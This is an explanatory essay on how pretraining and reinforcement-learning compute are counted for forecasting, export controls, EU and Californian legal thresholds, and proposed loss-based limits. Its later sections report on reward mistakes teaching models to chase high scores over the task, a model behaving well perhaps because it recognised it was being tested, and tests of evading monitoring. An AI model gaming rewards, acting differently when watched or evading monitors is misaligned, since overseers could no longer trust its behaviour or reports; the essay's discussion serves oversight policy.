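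Measured in FLOP, RL's share of Olmo's training is very small compared with the 20 to 28 percent that Shen and colleagues derived for chess. If the invented formula with a = 12 and b = 4 applied, a developer with an RL share of 0.5 percent would need more than twice the total compute to match the result of the best split. With a share of 8 percent, as in Olmo's GPU-hours, the developer would need only about 14 percent more. Since GPU-hours are closer to what a developer pays for, Olmo's split may be more reasonable than it looks in FLOP. However, nobody has measured a and b for Olmo, and its developers also wanted a general model rather than the highest score on tasks they could use for RL.

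The estimate for late 2026 is far above anything in the chess experiments. For 89 percent to be the best share under the formula, a tenfold increase in post-training would have to add about eight times as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining. That is possible if pretraining has become much less productive, but the rapid fall in both companies' losses during 2026 makes it less likely. A more ordinary explanation is that post-training uses hardware less efficiently, so it takes up a larger share of a company's machines than of the operations they perform. The companies may also be investing in RL for tasks that the benchmarks in these studies don't cover.

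RL's share of a company's training compute also differs from its share for a single model when several models share a base. Suppose a company spends 75 units of compute pretraining one base model and 25 units on RL, divided equally among three models built from it. RL takes 25 percent of the company's training compute. But each finished model has had 75 units of pretraining and only 8.3 units of RL, so RL makes up 10 percent of that model's training compute.

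## Which compute forecasters and regulators should count

Developers know how much compute each training stage used, even if they disagree about where one stage ends. Forecasters and regulators usually have only a single estimate of a model's total training compute, or they know only the size of a company's data centres. Whether this information is enough depends on which view of pretraining and RL is right.

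### What each view implies for forecasts

If the base model strictly limits what RL can reach, the largest pretraining runs and the data behind them should predict frontier capabilities. A forecaster would track the construction of large clusters and estimate what each could train. The forecaster would have some warning before a release, because post-training takes place between pretraining and release.

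That method would have failed in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, but the best score on Epoch AI's index began to grow 90 percent faster in April, and METR's task lengths began to grow 40 percent faster in October. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more emphasis on RL. In 2026 the method would have failed in the opposite direction, because loss began to fall much faster and capability scores didn't speed up to match.

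If RL adds capability of its own, total training compute is the better figure, but forecasters also have to ask whether developers have enough suitable tasks to use it on. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel describes how data companies hire specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write exemplary market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and grading rubrics. The industry that sells this data and the RL environments built on it earns billions of dollars a year. Forecasters could guess which skills will improve next from the kinds of experts it is hiring, which compute totals don't show.

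Dwarkesh also thinks data explains why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A trailing lab can collect a leading lab's outputs through a public interface, but it can't copy training tricks that way. If he is right, the trailing lab can achieve more than its own compute suggests, because the leader's compute produced much of its training data.

If pretraining and RL multiply each other's returns, a forecaster needs compute figures for both. Under the invented formula with a = 12 and b = 4, a developer that raises RL's share of a fixed budget from 1 to 25 percent gains 4.1 points, while its pretraining compute falls by about a quarter. A forecaster who counts only pretraining compute would expect a worse model, and one who counts only the total would expect no change. Both might mistake this one-time gain for a new trend. If a better base model gains more from the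 same RL, as in the chess experiments, the forecaster also needs to know which base model the developer started from.

Even good compute figures for both training stages would leave much of the difference in models' capabilities unexplained. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4, released five months earlier, with less than 1 percent of Grok 4's estimated training compute. That estimate is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the two models to have used similar amounts of compute.

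### Where the computation takes place

Pretraining needs fast connections between chips. Each group of chips processes part of a batch and computes adjustments to the parameters, and all the groups have to combine their adjustments before the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every group produces 2 terabytes of adjustments per step. A connection of 100 gigabits per second between two cities would take 160 seconds to carry them, but a step usually takes well under a minute. Developers can spread pretraining over several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini models, but they need very fast networks.

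Generating rollouts requires far less communication. A site has to receive the current model, about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, and send back text, only tens of kilobytes for a 10,000-token rollout. The same connection would deliver the model in 80 seconds, and a software-engineering rollout can take an hour and a half, so a remote site would lose little time waiting for new versions. It also needs only enough chips to hold the model, perhaps one or two servers. In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect demonstrated this by training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on rollouts generated by contributors' GPUs around the world.

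Observers who track large clusters therefore learn more about pretraining than about RL. Someone who finds 200,000 linked chips can estimate the largest pretraining run they allow. Two hundred sites with a thousand chips each could generate as many rollouts as that cluster and attract far less attention. Developers can also switch machines between generating rollouts and serving customers, and an inspector who saw a machine generating text would have trouble telling which it was doing. RL updates still need linked chips, though these can be idle much of the time while they wait for rollouts.

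Export controls have a related problem. The US rules of 2023 restrict chips mainly by arithmetic speed, but the speed of generating tokens depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with those rules. It has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed and about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for pretraining but good for generating the rollouts used in RL. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, then agreed that summer to allow sales again under licence. A rule based only on arithmetic speed restricts pretraining more than RL. This is reasonable if pretraining limits what RL can achieve, but it leaves a serious gap if RL adds capability of its own.

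### What the legal thresholds count

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between training stages. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 includes compute used for methods meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL plainly fits this description, although the recital doesn't name it.

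California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely.

Counting RL compute can push a model over a regulatory threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 40 billion × 35 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the European threshold. The developer then runs RL with 120 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, or 6 trillion tokens in total. That is about 23 times as many rollouts as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

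| What the developer counts | RL operations per parameter per token | RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | – | – | 8.40 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining and RL updates | 6 | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 9.84 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus generating rollouts | 8 | 1.92 × 10²⁴ | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus a frozen reference copy | 10 | 2.40 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |

The model crosses the threshold only if generating rollouts counts as training. This step doesn't change the model's parameters, but the recital's mention of synthetic data suggests that generating rollouts should count, because they are text that a model produces for its own training.

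A regulator who estimated compute from GPU-hours could get a very different answer. Olmo's post-training took about 17 times as many GPU-hours per operation as its pretraining. If the same ratio held here, and the regulator assumed that the chips ran as efficiently in RL as in pretraining, they would estimate 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL alone, four times the threshold.

Synthetic data can have the same effect as RL. Suppose the developer skips RL but uses an older model with 100 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text. Generating the text takes 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The European wording includes this compute, while California's definition is unclear. If the developer pretrains five models on the same text, neither the recital nor the Californian definition specifies whether to count all of the generation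 compute toward each model or only a fifth of it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modification consists of RL, that means RL must make up more than a quarter of the combined total. The 28 percent share that worked best for the largest models in the chess study would exceed this threshold, while Olmo's half a percent would fall far below it.

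Counting compute one model at a time may be a bigger weakness than any ambiguity about RL. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

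### Progress without faster growth in compute

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

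METR found only that growth in training compute hadn't sped up enough to explain the faster progress, not that compute had stopped growing or mattering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in training compute multiplied by efficiency, which here includes better algorithms, data and RL tasks. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the product grows 12-fold. To gain twice as many points a year, the developer needs the product to grow 144-fold (12 × 12). If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold.

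The faster training efficiency grows, the sooner a fixed legal threshold goes out of date. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 25 months, while at 36-fold growth the same drop would take less than eight months. At the faster rate, if regulators lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could train models with that capability below the new threshold within eight months.

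METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI mainly assisted people. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If progress only doubled, either they overestimated the help or the pace was limited by something other than their own work, such as compute for experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information.

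Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic gave METR historical data on pretraining and RL efficiency and on training compute in many areas, which is close to what anyone would need to work out how much each stage contributed. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check.

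Compute is still useful as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike a model's abilities. A regulator could set the compute threshold low enough to catch every plausible frontier model, even though it would also catch many ordinary ones, and then use tests of the finished models to decide which duties apply.

Regulators could also count all the compute a company uses for research, training and its own AI agents. They wouldn't have to separate rollouts from updates or divide the compute used to generate synthetic data among models, and the total would include the experiments that lead to better efficiency. This total would show which companies are most able to advance the frontier, but not how capable any particular model is.

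### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when efficiency improves. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason.

In OpenAI's essay, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, and then they would set the next limit. As PYMNTS points out, he gave no first limit or date, but he expects new transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are better at recognizing when they are being tested. If the loss of OpenAI's released models kept falling at its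 2026 rate, it would enter that range around April 2027, and unreleased models would get there sooner.

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress outside pretraining, above all from written reasoning. And nobody knows how low it can go, which makes it hard to space the limits sensibly. For example, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only 22 percent if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects a small improvement near the minimum to bring a larger gain in intelligence than the same improvement does now.

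Suleyman suggests comparing companies' models by their loss in bits per byte of text. In an invented example, one company's tokens average 4 bytes and its loss is 0.82 per token, while a rival's tokens average 3.5 bytes and its loss is 0.73. Dividing each loss by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the token length gives 0.296 bits per byte for the first company and 0.301 for the rival. The rival has a lower loss per token but predicts the text slightly worse. Companies would also need common test data that none of them had trained on. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind raise another objection, that a model with a low score isn't necessarily accurate.

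Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most obvious being that it misses the effect of RL. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Developers could also easily make their loss look worse, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument. They usually shrink the updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule and report a higher loss without weakening the finished model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* claims that skipping this step improves later fine-tuning. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to get a worse score on a broad capabilities index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors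 would be more likely to notice.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive RL, or lead them to slip next-token training into the RL stage. He thinks this could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the reward for one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. He cites an automated audit of four models that entered post-training together, in which those with stronger bases misbehaved less. Lower scores are better, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

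Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. A comparison of four base models also can't show what would happen if a developer gave a small model much more RL, the case that worries him.

Stronger pretraining risks leaving less written reasoning to monitor. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without it as loss falls. Kaplan replies that stronger base models also make better monitors, and thinks that limiting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted would be riskier overall.

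His counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning. It adds an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to allow such evaluators. Developers would wait some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research.

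Pachocki's limits would apply earlier, but Kaplan's would be better targeted. A developer can measure loss before RL begins, when it can still decide not to train the model further. It can measure the finished model's capabilities only after training, when staff may want to use the model and thieves may want to steal it. Anthropic has also acted before RL. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft. This also delays any RL Anthropic planned to run on that base model.
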